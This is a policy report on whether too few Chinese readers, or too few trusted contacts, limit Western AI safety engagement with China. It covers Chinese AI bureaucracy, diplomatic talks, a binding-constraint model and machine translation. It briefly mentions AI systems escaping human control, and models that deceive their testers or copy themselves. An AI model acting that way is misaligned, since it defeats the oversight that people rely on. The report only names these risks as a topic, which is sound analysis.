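# Language skill or access and trust: which limits AI safety engagement with China

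## What the disagreement is about

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers in both countries worry that such systems could cause a catastrophe that crosses borders, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Since the late 2010s, a small number of people in the West have tried to inform, talk with or influence people in China about AI risk, or to inform Western decisions about China's AI policy. They translate documents, write reports, organise meetings between experts and brief officials. This report calls that work engagement with China.

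The people who staff and fund AI safety engagement with China disagree about what limits it. Some say the main limit is language, because too few people who work on AI risk can read Chinese sources. Others say it is access and trust, because too few have relationships and credibility with Chinese officials and the experts who advise them. A funder who can pay only one salary may have to choose between someone who reads Chinese and someone with trusted contacts in Beijing.

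### The case for language

Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing about AI in his newsletter ChinAI, gave the clearest statement of the language claim. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) reports his conclusion, after 48 issues, that most Chinese researchers can read English and nearly every major Western development appears in Chinese at once, while little Chinese work appears in English. Ding also thought at the time that Westerners overestimated Chinese AI.

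The argument for language skill, in its strongest form, is that Western governments and AI companies act on what they believe China is doing. If they wrongly believe that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence, they may race too, while the documents that would correct them sit on public websites in a language they cannot read. Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025) give an example in *China x AI Reference list*. A 2022 report from a Washington think tank implied that China wanted human-level AI in order to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. Wagner and colleagues argue that, on a closer reading, the policies quoted in the report point to a more commercial aim, a larger market share for Chinese firms. But the think tank's researchers had read the Chinese policies, so if Wagner and colleagues are right, they misinterpreted them. Wagner and colleagues also warn that understanding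 this field is "really hard even with Chinese language skills".

### The case for access and trust

The rival claim, that access and trust limit engagement, can start from the same asymmetry. If Chinese researchers read English, Western arguments already reach them. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes major Chinese technology and finance outlets covering Western essays on advanced AI, and suggests that academics and journalists bring these ideas into the regulatory process. It is harder to give Chinese researchers a reason to take a particular foreigner seriously, or to tell that foreigner anything that is not already in print, than to reach them with text.

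RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that the two countries may someday need to cooperate, for example over dangerous biotechnology or a failure of autonomous weapons. That cooperation might depend on American engagement with Chinese experts now, to build relationships, knowledge of counterparts and "some degree of trust". The think tank IAPS, in *International AI safety dialogues*, likewise advises organisers to create high-trust relationships among participants. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is blunter. Its writer found that expatriates and people outside China filled the Chinese AI safety forums, mostly repeating or translating Western concepts in English. On this view, more translation will achieve little until people whom Chinese intellectuals respect take up the subject.

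"Trust" here can mean one government's belief that another will do what it says, or personal trust between experts who meet repeatedly. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls trust between the superpowers "both unrealistic and unnecessary". He wants dialogue to make each side more confident that the other understands the risks, whatever its intentions. A commentary in China-US Focus also dismisses "strategic mutual trust" on AI as unrealistic. Both refer to trust between governments, while RAND's modest phrase more naturally refers to the personal kind. The access claim needs only personal trust and what might be called standing, which means being someone the other side thinks worth hearing.

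### A guide that asked for both

An early and influential piece of careers advice contains both claims. It comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways to do good. *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, first published in February 2018 and edited since, urged readers to become China specialists and called for outstanding written and spoken Chinese. It also reported that organisations struggled to find people connected to relevant Chinese experts, and summed up the need as "a lot more expertise and connections".

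80,000 Hours was arguing against mass outreach in China, which it thought risky and hard to reverse, when its guide called knowledge "the key bottleneck". It was contrasting knowledge with publicity, and it planned to gain that knowledge through a small number of strong connections with experts in China. The line therefore isn't a pure language-and-knowledge position, although it sounds like one on its own. *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism* also links contacts with understanding, arguing that one person who speaks the language and really grasps the ideas is worth more than thousands who know them superficially.

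gpcn, an account on the Effective Altruism Forum, later reported that the group working on China grew after the guide and helped get Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* translated into Chinese. Ding thought ideas already flowed well in that direction, from English to Chinese.

80,000 Hours' later career review, *China-related AI safety and governance*, repeats Ding's point and recommends translation as a job. It also says that fit for these roles depends heavily on "experience, networking ability, language, and citizenship". The Chinese field has grown since the LessWrong writer knew of one group in China doing technical work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). The review lists safety research at Peking, Tsinghua, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, among others. 80,000 Hours gives mixed advice on how much Chinese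 is enough. In *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)*, it looks for people who might be able to write a newspaper article in Chinese, but also says that learning to write the language "isn't clearly worth it".

None of these authors argues that only language skill matters or that only access and trust do. Ding describes a gap in understanding but does not call relationships worthless, and RAND counts better knowledge of Chinese counterparts among the benefits of relationships. The remaining dispute is over the binding constraint, meaning which addition to the field's existing readers of Chinese and contacts would improve results most.

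### Four tasks

"Engagement" is too broad a word to settle this with, because it covers four tasks that call on different abilities:

1. reading Chinese sources;
2. getting a meeting with people who make or shape policy;
3. being believed once in the room;
4. reaching people with a mandate, meaning authority from their government to discuss or agree something.

Language matters most for the first task. Success at one task does not carry over to the next. An analyst may read every draft standard but have nobody in Beijing to ask about them. A retired ambassador who has dinner with a vice-minister but does not know Chinese may miss that the relevant regulation changed last month. A professor who believes a foreign colleague's warning may have no power to act on it.

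### Who makes Chinese AI policy

Access to China means access to particular people or organizations there. Wagner and colleagues caution against statements like "China does X", since even the party-state consists of bodies and people with their own plans. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) maps them in detail.

The Communist Party ranks above the state, and Xi Jinping leads its top body, the Politburo Standing Committee. Cai Qi, a committee member and Xi's chief of staff, holds a post on the party commission that oversees the internet regulator. Ding Xuexiang, another member, is executive vice premier and handles economic planning and technology policy. Ministries and agencies below them divide responsibility for AI.

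| Body | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, algorithms and data; registers generative AI services |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy and technical standards |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, investment, computing infrastructure |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research funding and innovation policy |
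| Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) | Represents China in international AI talks |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Network security, cybercrime, intelligence |
| People's Liberation Army | Military uses and risks |

No body on this list both specialises in judging the dangers of the most advanced models and has authority over the others. The foreign ministry, which foreigners meet first, lacks the rank to direct the other bodies and relies on outside experts.

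Many of those experts have close ties to the state. Most Chinese think tanks and university departments have some government affiliation, and according to the 80,000 Hours review, this gives them a more direct route to policy than many American or British think tanks have. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology answers to MIIT. Xue Lan, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is the institute's honorary dean and heads a second Tsinghua centre, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has linked several of these institutions since February 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) took a speech by Xi as a sign that the group may be influencing the leadership. This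 evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single speech.

Tencent and Alibaba also discuss policy with officials and the public through their research institutes, and industry experts help write the technical standards. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, connects many of these people with their Western counterparts.

Advisers are the easiest people for a visiting foreigner to meet. According to the Asia Society, some of the most important officials may rarely deal with Americans.

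### Three kinds of talks

Diplomats classify talks by whether officials attend and in what capacity. Track I means official talks between governments. The United States and China held one such meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, with support from the technical agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

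In Track 1.5 dialogues, officials join outside experts but take part in an unofficial capacity, according to USIP (the United States Institute of Peace). The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue met in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026) reports that around 40 people took part, including officials, business leaders and academics, and that the head of the Communist Party's International Department led the Chinese delegation. Wang Huning of the Politburo Standing Committee met the American delegates the day before the dialogue, China Daily (2026) reported. People outside government can hardly get higher access than that, although the agenda covered trade, healthcare and food security as well as AI.

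NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes Track II as a purely unofficial channel. Experts and former officials talk, and none of them can commit a government. Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS have run a Track II dialogue on AI since 2019. Europeans also hold such talks. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises four rounds that CISS held in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation.

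### A third view

Some specialists think that neither language nor access is the main problem. The Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution that can both test advanced models and speak with authority about them, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap". In the US, for example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests companies' models under voluntary agreements but has no regulatory power. The Asia Society still considers mistrust and rivalry fundamental, but says weak bureaucracies explain why moments of political will produce so little. Accordingly, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want both delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts.

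Political will can also disappear. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. More interpreters would not have prevented this. Kimmel also asked seven former American officials and six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue, while the other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The survey is weak evidence because it covered only thirteen people, found through Kimmel's contacts and referrals, but the more pessimistic group was the one with experience of talks with Chinese officials.

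Contacts can still be useful under the third view. The Asia Society considers China's network of safety experts the most likely source of the working-level expertise and trust that a government channel will need. But the third view implies that more people who can read Chinese, or more introductions, may achieve little in a year when neither government has authorized anyone to act.

### Two audiences

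Much of the disagreement arises because it is unclear who is supposed to act on the results. Engagement may be aimed at decision-makers in Beijing or in Washington, London and Brussels. Ding's complaint is about what Westerners understand, so having more readers of Chinese would mainly help Western decision-makers. RAND's advice concerns relations with Chinese experts and is compatible with Ding's complaint. Sheehan's argument strengthens the case for informing decision-makers at home, since he expects the most consequential decisions to be made within each country, based on its own interests.

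There is some interest in Washington in improving language skills. Han reported in *US government should improve Chinese expertise and language skills* that witnesses urged a congressional advisory commission to support more Chinese expertise and language training. However, the hearing was about countering Beijing's influence campaigns, so the case for language skills in AI safety would have to be made separately.

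Analysts in Western capitals also need access and trust. An analyst who finds something important in a Chinese standard still has to get a meeting with a minister's adviser and be believed. When 80,000 Hours wrote about trust in its 2018 guide, it meant that China specialists needed to be trusted by the Western organisations that would use their assessments.

Gaining credibility with one audience can reduce credibility with the other. The career review cites Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, who suggested that long stays in China or close, continuing contact with Chinese nationals could make a US security clearance harder to get. The same stays and contacts build a network in Beijing. The US government sends mixed signals, since its Boren Awards, which fund language study by aspiring federal employees, list China among the preferred destinations.

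## How to tell which shortage is binding

"Binding constraint" is an economist's term. When an organisation needs several inputs to reach a goal, the shadow price of an input is how much results would improve with one more unit of it and everything else unchanged. *Why do we need diagnostics?*, from the development consultancy OPM, explains that a diagnosis ends by comparing shadow prices to identify the binding constraint. Here a unit might be one more analyst who reads Chinese, or one more colleague whom an adviser in Beijing will agree to see.

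In *Growth Diagnostics* (2005), Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco turned the idea into a method for choosing economic reforms. Brazil and El Salvador both reformed a great deal in the 1990s but then grew slowly. Workers in both countries had little schooling by Latin American standards, so lack of education was a plausible cause in each. But the returns to education were just about the highest in Latin America in Brazil and below the regional average in El Salvador. More schooling might therefore have helped Brazil grow. In El Salvador it would probably have lowered the returns to schooling without raising incomes much, because something else was holding back investment.

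Finding that very few people in AI safety can read Chinese doesn't establish that language is the binding constraint, though it may be. According to Santos and Hani in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, a skill is a binding constraint only when it is scarcer than the other things people need in order to use it. For the same reason, finding that few people have good contacts in Beijing wouldn't establish that access is the binding constraint.

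### Substitutes and complements

A shortage matters less when something else can do the same job. Two people who can each introduce a visitor to the same ministry are substitutes. If each has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. The second contact therefore adds 21 percentage points, compared with 30 for the first, and a tenth would add about one.

Other inputs are complements, meaning each is worth more when the others are present. In the extreme case, an input is useless alone. An interpreter can't contribute if there are no meetings, for example, and adding a second interpreter doesn't help.

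The steps of engagement are also complements, though usually weaker ones, because each step can partly succeed. We can model this by multiplying the chances of success at each step. Economists call such a process an O-ring technology, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a Western group wants a Chinese official to act on a warning about AI. It must read the relevant Chinese documents correctly, get a meeting, be believed, and reach someone with a mandate. Let the chances be 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, where each number assumes that the earlier steps went well. These figures are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. The overall chance of success is

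0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0216,

or about 2%. Perfect reading would raise it to 0.024, a gain of 11%. Doubling the chance of a meeting, from 0.3 to 0.6, would double the overall chance to 0.0432.

That comparison slightly understates the value of improving reading, because the chance of success at that step is already above 50% and can't double. A better comparison is the effect of adding one percentage point at each step. If P is the overall chance and p is the chance at one step, then raising p by a small amount d raises P by P × d/p. The gain per unit increase in p is therefore P/p, which is highest at the step where p is lowest.

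| Step | Chance now | Overall chance if this step were certain | Relative gain from one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading correctly | 0.9 | 0.024 | 1.1% |
| Getting the meeting | 0.3 | 0.072 | 3.3% |
| Being believed | 0.4 | 0.054 | 2.5% |
| Reaching someone with a mandate | 0.2 | 0.108 | 5.0% |

On these numbers, the binding constraint is the mandate, which neither side of the language-or-access dispute puts first. The answer depends on the inputs. Someone who thinks Western groups misread Chinese documents most of the time would put 0.3 in the first row, and reading would then matter as much as getting a meeting. Much of the disagreement about language is about how often these misreadings happen.

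Easing one shortage also changes the shadow price of the other. If the group doubles its chance of a meeting, one more point of reading skill adds twice as much to the overall chance as before, because each well-read briefing is twice as likely to reach a Chinese counterpart. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco describe something similar in the Dominican Republic. The country grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, without fixing its weak institutions. Those institutions held the economy back more as it grew, and a banking crisis ended the boom in 2002.

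*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the multiplying model to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks. The worker then has more time for the remaining tasks, and doing those well becomes more valuable. If software can translate a Chinese standard adequately, an analyst's hours are worth more in the parts of the job that software does badly, whichever those turn out to be.

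### What can change the ranking

A funder has to weigh each step's shadow price against the cost of improving that step. The gain in the overall chance per dollar is P/p multiplied by the number of points that a dollar adds at that step. Suppose, again with invented figures, that $20,000 of translation would raise the chance of reading from 0.9 to 1, while $500,000 of travel, hosting and salaries would raise the chance of a meeting from 0.3 to 0.4. The meeting grant would do three times as much good in total, but the translation grant would do about eight times as much per dollar. Reaching someone with a mandate has the highest shadow price, but if no amount of money would bring a private group closer to doing so, that step is irrelevant to the group's budget. It may still be a reason to expect less from every grant.

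An organization can get Chinese language skill by training someone, which is slow, or by hiring someone who already reads Chinese, which avoids the training. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reviewed the State Department's language training in *Foreign Language Proficiency Has Improved, but Efforts to Reduce Gaps Need Evaluation* (2017). A diplomat who starts Chinese from nothing needs about 88 weeks to reach general professional proficiency, compared with 24 to 30 for French or Spanish. The first 44 weeks bring the learner only to a level sufficient for routine social demands and limited work.

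The ranking can also change because the steps affect one another. The example treated them as separate, but a visitor who has read the latest draft regulation in the original may be more credible. If perfect reading also raised the chance of being believed from 0.4 to 0.5, the overall chance would be 0.03, and the gain from reading would be 39% instead of 11%. *Growth Diagnostics* includes a separate term for such links in its formal model, but advises looking for large direct effects because the links are nearly impossible to work out in advance. That is reasonable for a finance ministry choosing among dozens of reforms, but with four steps and one plausible link, leaving the link out seems a mistake, since it could more than triple the value of language skill.

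Some evidence links language skill to access and trust. American diplomats told GAO that speaking the local language brought them better access, more rapport and more respect. In China, one diplomat whose Chinese was slightly above the professional standard spent a whole night explaining the American position on cybersecurity to Chinese officials and settling documents with them. A colleague at the standard level said he could not have done the same. These are diplomats' own accounts, and they mostly concern speaking, so someone who reads Chinese well but speaks it haltingly may benefit less.

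Easing one shortage can also make another worse. In the growth model, removing one distortion can leave a country worse off if it aggravates another. Similarly, if an unprepared group suddenly gets more meetings, more people in Beijing might decide it isn't worth hearing.

The chain is different when the audience is Western. An analyst who wants to correct a false belief in Washington needs no Chinese meetings. Suppose the chance of reading correctly is 0.9, of getting a Western official's attention 0.5, and of changing that official's decision 0.3, for an overall chance of 0.135. Perfect reading raises this to 0.15. The relative gain is still 11%, because the probabilities are multiplied and the other steps don't affect the percentage. But the absolute gain is 0.015, about six times the gain in the Beijing example, because the remaining steps are more likely to succeed. More introductions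 in Beijing would not improve the odds in this chain unless conversations there help the analyst interpret the documents. Whether the Western chain deserves funding also depends on how much a changed decision in Washington is worth compared with one in Beijing, which this calculation does not estimate.

### Tests an outsider can apply

A funder can't look up these probabilities and has to infer them from signs. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) sets out four tests for identifying the binding constraint on an economy, which Santos and Hani adapt to skills. If a skill is the binding constraint, employers should pay a lot for it, and results should improve when its supply grows. People should also make an effort to get around the shortage, and activities that need little of the skill should do better than those that need a lot.

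Mercer-Blackman complains in *Constraints to growth* that the method seldom produces priorities when development banks use it, because they can show almost anything to be a major constraint in some context. That danger is just as great here, where a language teacher and a retired ambassador can each give examples of the shortage they know best. But the tests do make people state claims that can be checked. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, counts this among their uses, because anyone who recommends a reform must be assuming some model of the economy, and the model implies evidence that one can check. A funder can ask an applicant which step a grant would improve, by how much, and what the funder would see if the applicant were right.

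If organisations advertise for Chinese-language analysts and cannot fill the posts, language skill looks scarce. In September 2016, 31% of the State Department's overseas posts that required a foreign language were either vacant or held by someone who fell short of the requirement. But a shortage of speakers was only part of the explanation. The department had kept some Americans of Chinese descent out of China posts because they had relatives there, and it generally limited tours to two or three years, which made long training less attractive. Its personnel officials mainly blamed Congress for not fully funding the extra staff needed to cover for colleagues in training. Santos and Hani would call part of this misallocation, where the skill exists but rules or preferences keep it from the employers who need it.

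A post can also stay open because the employer offers too little or wants an ideal candidate. Veneri (1999), in *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, warns that vacancies alone do not prove a shortage, and her own test shows how hard shortages are to identify. She looked for American occupations in which employment and pay had grown unusually fast between 1992 and 1997 while unemployment was unusually low. Seven of 68 occupations met these criteria, but she found independent reports of a shortage for only one, special education teachers.

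The opposite error is also possible. Veneri cites an old distinction between a shortage at the going wage and a shortage relative to a social goal, such as enough teachers for small classes. People who say the world needs more readers of Chinese AI policy usually seem to mean the second kind, which can exist without any vacancies if nobody has funded the posts.

Harvard's Growth Lab expects a binding constraint to be scarce and therefore expensive. If employers pay much more for contacts than for Chinese language skills, contacts are probably the scarcer of the two.

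The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from American lobbying. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) examined federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2008. The study counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to his or her campaigns, and as experts if they concentrated on a narrow range of issues. Clients paid 3 to 5% more when the team included a relevant specialist, and 8 to 10% more when it included someone with a relevant connection. Expertise still mattered, since politicians were more willing to deal with lobbyists from the opposing party when those lobbyists were specialists, but it was easier to replace than connections. When an issue became prominent, specialists in it earned no more than before, because other lobbyists started working on it.

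This is moderately good evidence that access can be scarcer than knowledge in a trade that needs both. It transfers poorly to China because these lobbyists were working in their own country and language, and a foreigner cannot build a relationship with a Chinese vice-minister through campaign donations. Pay is also a poor measure of scarcity among nonprofits. Veneri gives the example of a school system that cannot find mathematics teachers because it pays every teacher on the same scale. Similarly, a think tank with fixed salary bands could badly need people who read Chinese but pay them no premium, while a former official with excellent contacts might offer them for free.

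If Western officials and researchers ignore accurate, freely available translations of important documents, more translation is unlikely to help much. Similarly, when emigrants from El Salvador began to send far more money home, investment there did not rise, which suggested that a lack of savings had not been holding it back.

It is hard to know which translations people use, because officials rarely cite what they read and download counts include casual readers. A translation may also go unused for three years and then matter a great deal in the week when a government has to respond to a new Chinese rule. Another possibility is that translations go unused because the translators picked the wrong documents. In that case the shortage is of judgment about what to translate, which takes both Chinese and knowledge of AI policy.

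If a delegation gets a meeting and then asks questions that published documents already answer, it had enough access but too little knowledge. Several such meetings would be a good reason to fund an analyst before another trip. Checking what the delegation needed to read, and in which language, would help show whether language skill was the problem, since it may have neglected material available in English. Participants' explanations are also suspect, because "we should have prepared better" is easier to tell a funder than "they had no authority to discuss it", and the hosts may never have told them which was true.

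When Chinese experts regularly turn down a well-prepared group, the most obvious explanation is that the group lacks access or standing. Refusals can also occur because an official cannot get permission to meet foreigners, or because relations between the two governments are temporarily bad. The best check is to find out whom else the same office was meeting at the time. If it was meeting other foreigners who work on AI, the group has a problem of its own that better introductions might solve. Better introductions probably wouldn't help if the office was meeting nobody. Refusals are hard to count, however, because organisations advertise the meetings they get, and people tend not to ask for meetings they expect to be denied.

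## Reading Chinese sources: what language skill adds to machine translation

Reading is the first of the four tasks, and the one software has changed most. The asymmetry Jeffrey Ding described in 2019 came partly from delays in translating Chinese work into English. Today an English speaker can paste a Chinese regulation into a chatbot and read it in English a minute later.

Machine translation removes most of the delay in reading a Chinese document, but only for someone who already has the document and can tell what it is. An analyst has to find a text, judge its authority, translate it, interpret it in light of earlier texts and notice what is missing. Software does some of these tasks much better than others.

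### Finding a document

The Chinese state publishes more than any team could read. *Lost in translation*, a 2026 article from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, reports that the state news agency Xinhua puts out about 15,000 articles a day in 11 languages and that the foreign ministry briefed the press 230 times in 2024. Software can search this material, translate it roughly and flag items that match a description.

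A trained reader mainly adds knowledge of where to look. When the American and Chinese leaders met in Beijing in 2026, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank published an assessment of relations between the two countries. The summit filled the news for two days, but War on the Rocks noted that the report got almost no coverage. The text was public and a machine could have translated it, so someone only had to know that the think tank's reports were worth checking. An expert can write this knowledge down once, as a list of sites and search terms for software to monitor.

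Before machine translation was good enough, English readers relied on people to choose documents as well as translate them. Issue 258 of Ding's ChinAI newsletter, *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, opened with a note that paid subscriptions had hit a lull. All readers get the same content, and those who can afford to pay fund it. Stanford University's DigiChina has done similar work on Chinese technology policy, though it is unclear whether it still publishes translations.

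The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University uses professional translators and an editor. CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2026) translates Chinese guidance on how government offices should use language models. The translation is dated 30 July 2026, more than nine months after the original was published on 10 October 2025. A chatbot could have given an English reader the gist the day the original came out, so the main value of CSET's version is wording that an analyst can safely quote.

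*The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* examines 335 Chinese texts and their English versions in Interpret: China, an archive at a Washington think tank. It concludes that the archive's choice of texts shapes its picture of China more than any systematic difference between the originals and the translations. With machine translation, an analyst who reads no Chinese can at least read Chinese texts that the archive leaves out.

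### Judging its authority

A chatbot can usually identify the body that issued a document and explain where it sits in the government, but deciding how much weight the text deserves is harder. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), including Ding, compared 44 American and Chinese documents on AI, which they read in the original languages. They limited the government documents to official national ones, but made an exception for two proposals for a Chinese AI law because they were so widely discussed. In English, such a proposal can look just like a statute, and citing it as law is a serious mistake even if the translation is accurate.

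State media need similar care. Victor (2024), in *China's Thickening Information Fog*, points out that censorship has one advantage for analysts. The Communist Party controls the news media so tightly that their coverage closely follows its preferences, so a change in wording can be an early sign of a policy change. For the same reason, an article in the state press is better evidence of what the leadership wants people to think than of what is happening.

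The usual tests of translation software don't measure whether it can make these judgments.

### Translating it

General tests of Chinese-English translation are now too easy to tell good systems apart. In *HardMTBench*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent ran 22 systems on one such test and had a language model score the results out of 100. Scores for Chinese into English ranged from 87 to 95. The researchers then built a harder test from 10,000 pairs of texts in 12 fields, including law, finance and military affairs. The average fell from 93 to 87, but the best system, GPT-5.5, still scored 91.

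A high overall score can hide differences in legal terminology. Across all systems and both directions, translations of the legal texts averaged 92 for quality, but only 59% of the legal terms matched the wording in the reference translation. This measure counts a valid synonym as a miss, so the real accuracy must be higher. But policy analysts often need the exact term to tell whether two regulations refer to the same duty.

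*DiscoX* (2025), a test of translating longer documents from ByteDance and Peking University, uses 200 expert texts that average about 1,700 tokens (words or parts of words). Human experts scored 80 out of 100, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 77. GPT-5 scored 84 into English and 69 into Chinese. The human score combines both directions, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-5 had caught up with experts at translating into English. The test is also hard on software by design, since it includes only texts on which two leading models had each failed at least eight checks. The choice of software matters a great deal, as Google Translate scored only 46 into English.

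Models that reason at length before answering were more likely to summarise or leave things out. In one case, an English passage on handling technical incidents lost a sentence about what each team needed to understand. Such omissions are more dangerous than clumsy wording because someone who cannot read the original gets no sign that anything is missing.

Some partial remedies require no Chinese. A second model can compare the translation with the original paragraph by paragraph. Better instructions may also help. When *DiscoX* used more detailed instructions and a different judge, the score of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 46 to 74, but the change of judge makes it impossible to say how much the instructions contributed. GDELT Project's *AI's Pivot To Fluency & Existential Non-Determinism* argues that software now favours smooth English over fidelity, and that a word can change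 from "grain" to "gas" to "weapons" when the software translates the same text again. It doesn't say how often this happens. An analyst can make use of this instability by translating a text several times and seeing where the versions disagree.

Policy documents have had less testing. *A BLEU-Based Evaluation of ChatGPT's Chinese-to-English Translation* (He and Ghassemiazghandi) tested ChatGPT on 100 passages from the Chinese government's 2023 work report, its main annual statement of policy. On a six-point scale, three experienced translators gave the English 5.53 for fluency and coherence but only 4.43 for cultural and ideological accuracy, because ChatGPT tended to replace specific political terms with generic ones. *A tale of two ‘contexts’* (Gao and Wang) compared ChatGPT-4o with human interpreters on Chinese speeches at the United Nations and found differences in pronouns, metaphors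 and modal verbs. The modal verbs could matter most to a policy analyst, since "must" creates an obligation and "should" may not.

*Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese* (Zhang, Beard and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek did well on articles from the newspaper Global Times but less well on novels. Even a short political sentence can be ambiguous. The paper gives the example of 美国会不同意, which can mean either "the US will not agree" or "the US Congress does not agree" because Chinese puts no spaces between words.

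Translation errors can also distort what Chinese readers learn from the West. In an article ChinAI published, a translator found that Google Translate and ChatGPT both translated "there was limited evidence" into Chinese that means there was evidence, with some limits. A Chinese reader of Western work on AI risk could think its authors made a stronger claim than they did.

Developers have since released stronger models than any in these studies, so today's software probably translates better. It is good enough for working out what a document is about. Its known weaknesses are in political and legal terms, which are often the words an analyst most needs to get right.

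### Interpreting it against earlier texts

In November 2020 the US State Department's Policy Planning Staff published a study of China's aims. Near the start, the study quoted a 2013 speech by Xi Jinping, part of which the Party journal Qiushi had printed in 2019. In the department's English version, Xi looked forward to "a future where we will win the initiative and have the dominant position". The staff used the line to argue that Beijing wants global hegemony.

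Johnston explains in *Translation Matters* why the translation is probably wrong. The Chinese reads 赢得主动、赢得优势、赢得未来, literally "win the initiative, win the advantage, win the future". The mark 、 separates items in a list, so the grammar doesn't suggest a series of steps leading to dominance. The middle term, youshi, can mean either a dominant position or an advantage, and official English versions of the slogan tend to use "advantage".

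Johnston then looked at where else the slogan appeared. Writers had applied it to high technology in Hunan province, the development of the city of Hohhot and the education of students. The website of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, had 24 articles containing it, on subjects as varied as the pandemic and lazy young officials. Only one of 381 articles on Xi's diplomatic thought contained it. Xinhua's guide to the Qiushi text left the slogan out, which would be strange if the slogan announced a grand strategy. Johnston concludes that the slogan is a rhetorical flourish and that Xi was talking about making socialism succeed within China.

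The evidence from Chinese usage is strong, but the official English translations are weaker evidence because Beijing has reasons to sound mild in English. Johnston also accepts that internal Party documents could support the American reading, though he knows of none.

The Defense Department used the mistranslation in its own reports, and Hal Brands, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, cited it when he argued that the debate over China's long-term intentions was growing stale. The documented consequence is that an unreliable quotation helped persuade influential people that the question of those intentions was settled. A government that considers it settled has less reason to explore an agreement with Beijing, on AI or anything else. But Johnston doesn't show that any particular decision would have gone differently without the mistranslation, and the State Department's study also cited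 other evidence.

A current model might well translate the phrase correctly. An AI agent with access to Chinese databases could also do Johnston's counting quickly. But someone has to suspect that a striking line is a stock phrase before asking for the count, and people who have read a lot of Party prose are the most likely to.

Stock phrases can also sound friendlier than they are. The Lowy Institute gives the example of "both sides should meet each other halfway". Read literally, it is an offer to share responsibility for repairing relations. But when Chinese officials used it during the diplomatic freeze with Australia from 2020 to 2022, they were blaming Australia and demanding that it change course.

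### Anquan: safety or security

The Chinese term for AI safety is ambiguous because anquan (安全) means both safety, as in preventing accidents, and security, as in protection from enemies. Food safety and national security are both anquan, so a translator into English has to choose between the two words.

Official translators sometimes render anquan as "security" and sometimes as "safety". The 2023 work report contains the phrase 发展要安全, literally "development must be anquan", which becomes "ensuring security in development" in the English version reproduced by He and Ghassemiazghandi. In 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for oversight of AI anquan, and the English version quoted by Siddiqui and colleagues is about ensuring "the safety of artificial intelligence".

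The Chinese word anquan can be translated as "safety", which may make a Western reader think of systems that escape human control, or as "security", which may suggest hackers, spies or censorship. The word covers all of these. When the Cyberspace Administration of China writes about the anquan of a chatbot, for instance, it is often concerned with forbidden political content. A reader who counts every Chinese document on AI anquan as evidence of concern about catastrophe will therefore overestimate that concern, but one who always translates the word as "security" may miss it where it exists.

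A trained reader uses context to tell whether anquan means safety or security. Guojia anquan is a fixed expression for national security. Elsewhere, the issuing body and the list of risks help most. If the document discusses models that deceive their testers or copy themselves, it deals with safety as AI safety researchers use the term. If it lists leaked data and banned content, the meaning is closer to security, though many documents mix the two.

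An analyst who doesn't read Chinese can manage this problem by telling the software to leave *anquan* untranslated, and a joint Chinese-American glossary of AI terms serves a similar purpose. A one-paragraph briefing is enough for a word this well known. Terms whose ambiguity nobody on the team has noticed are harder, because nobody thinks to ask about them.

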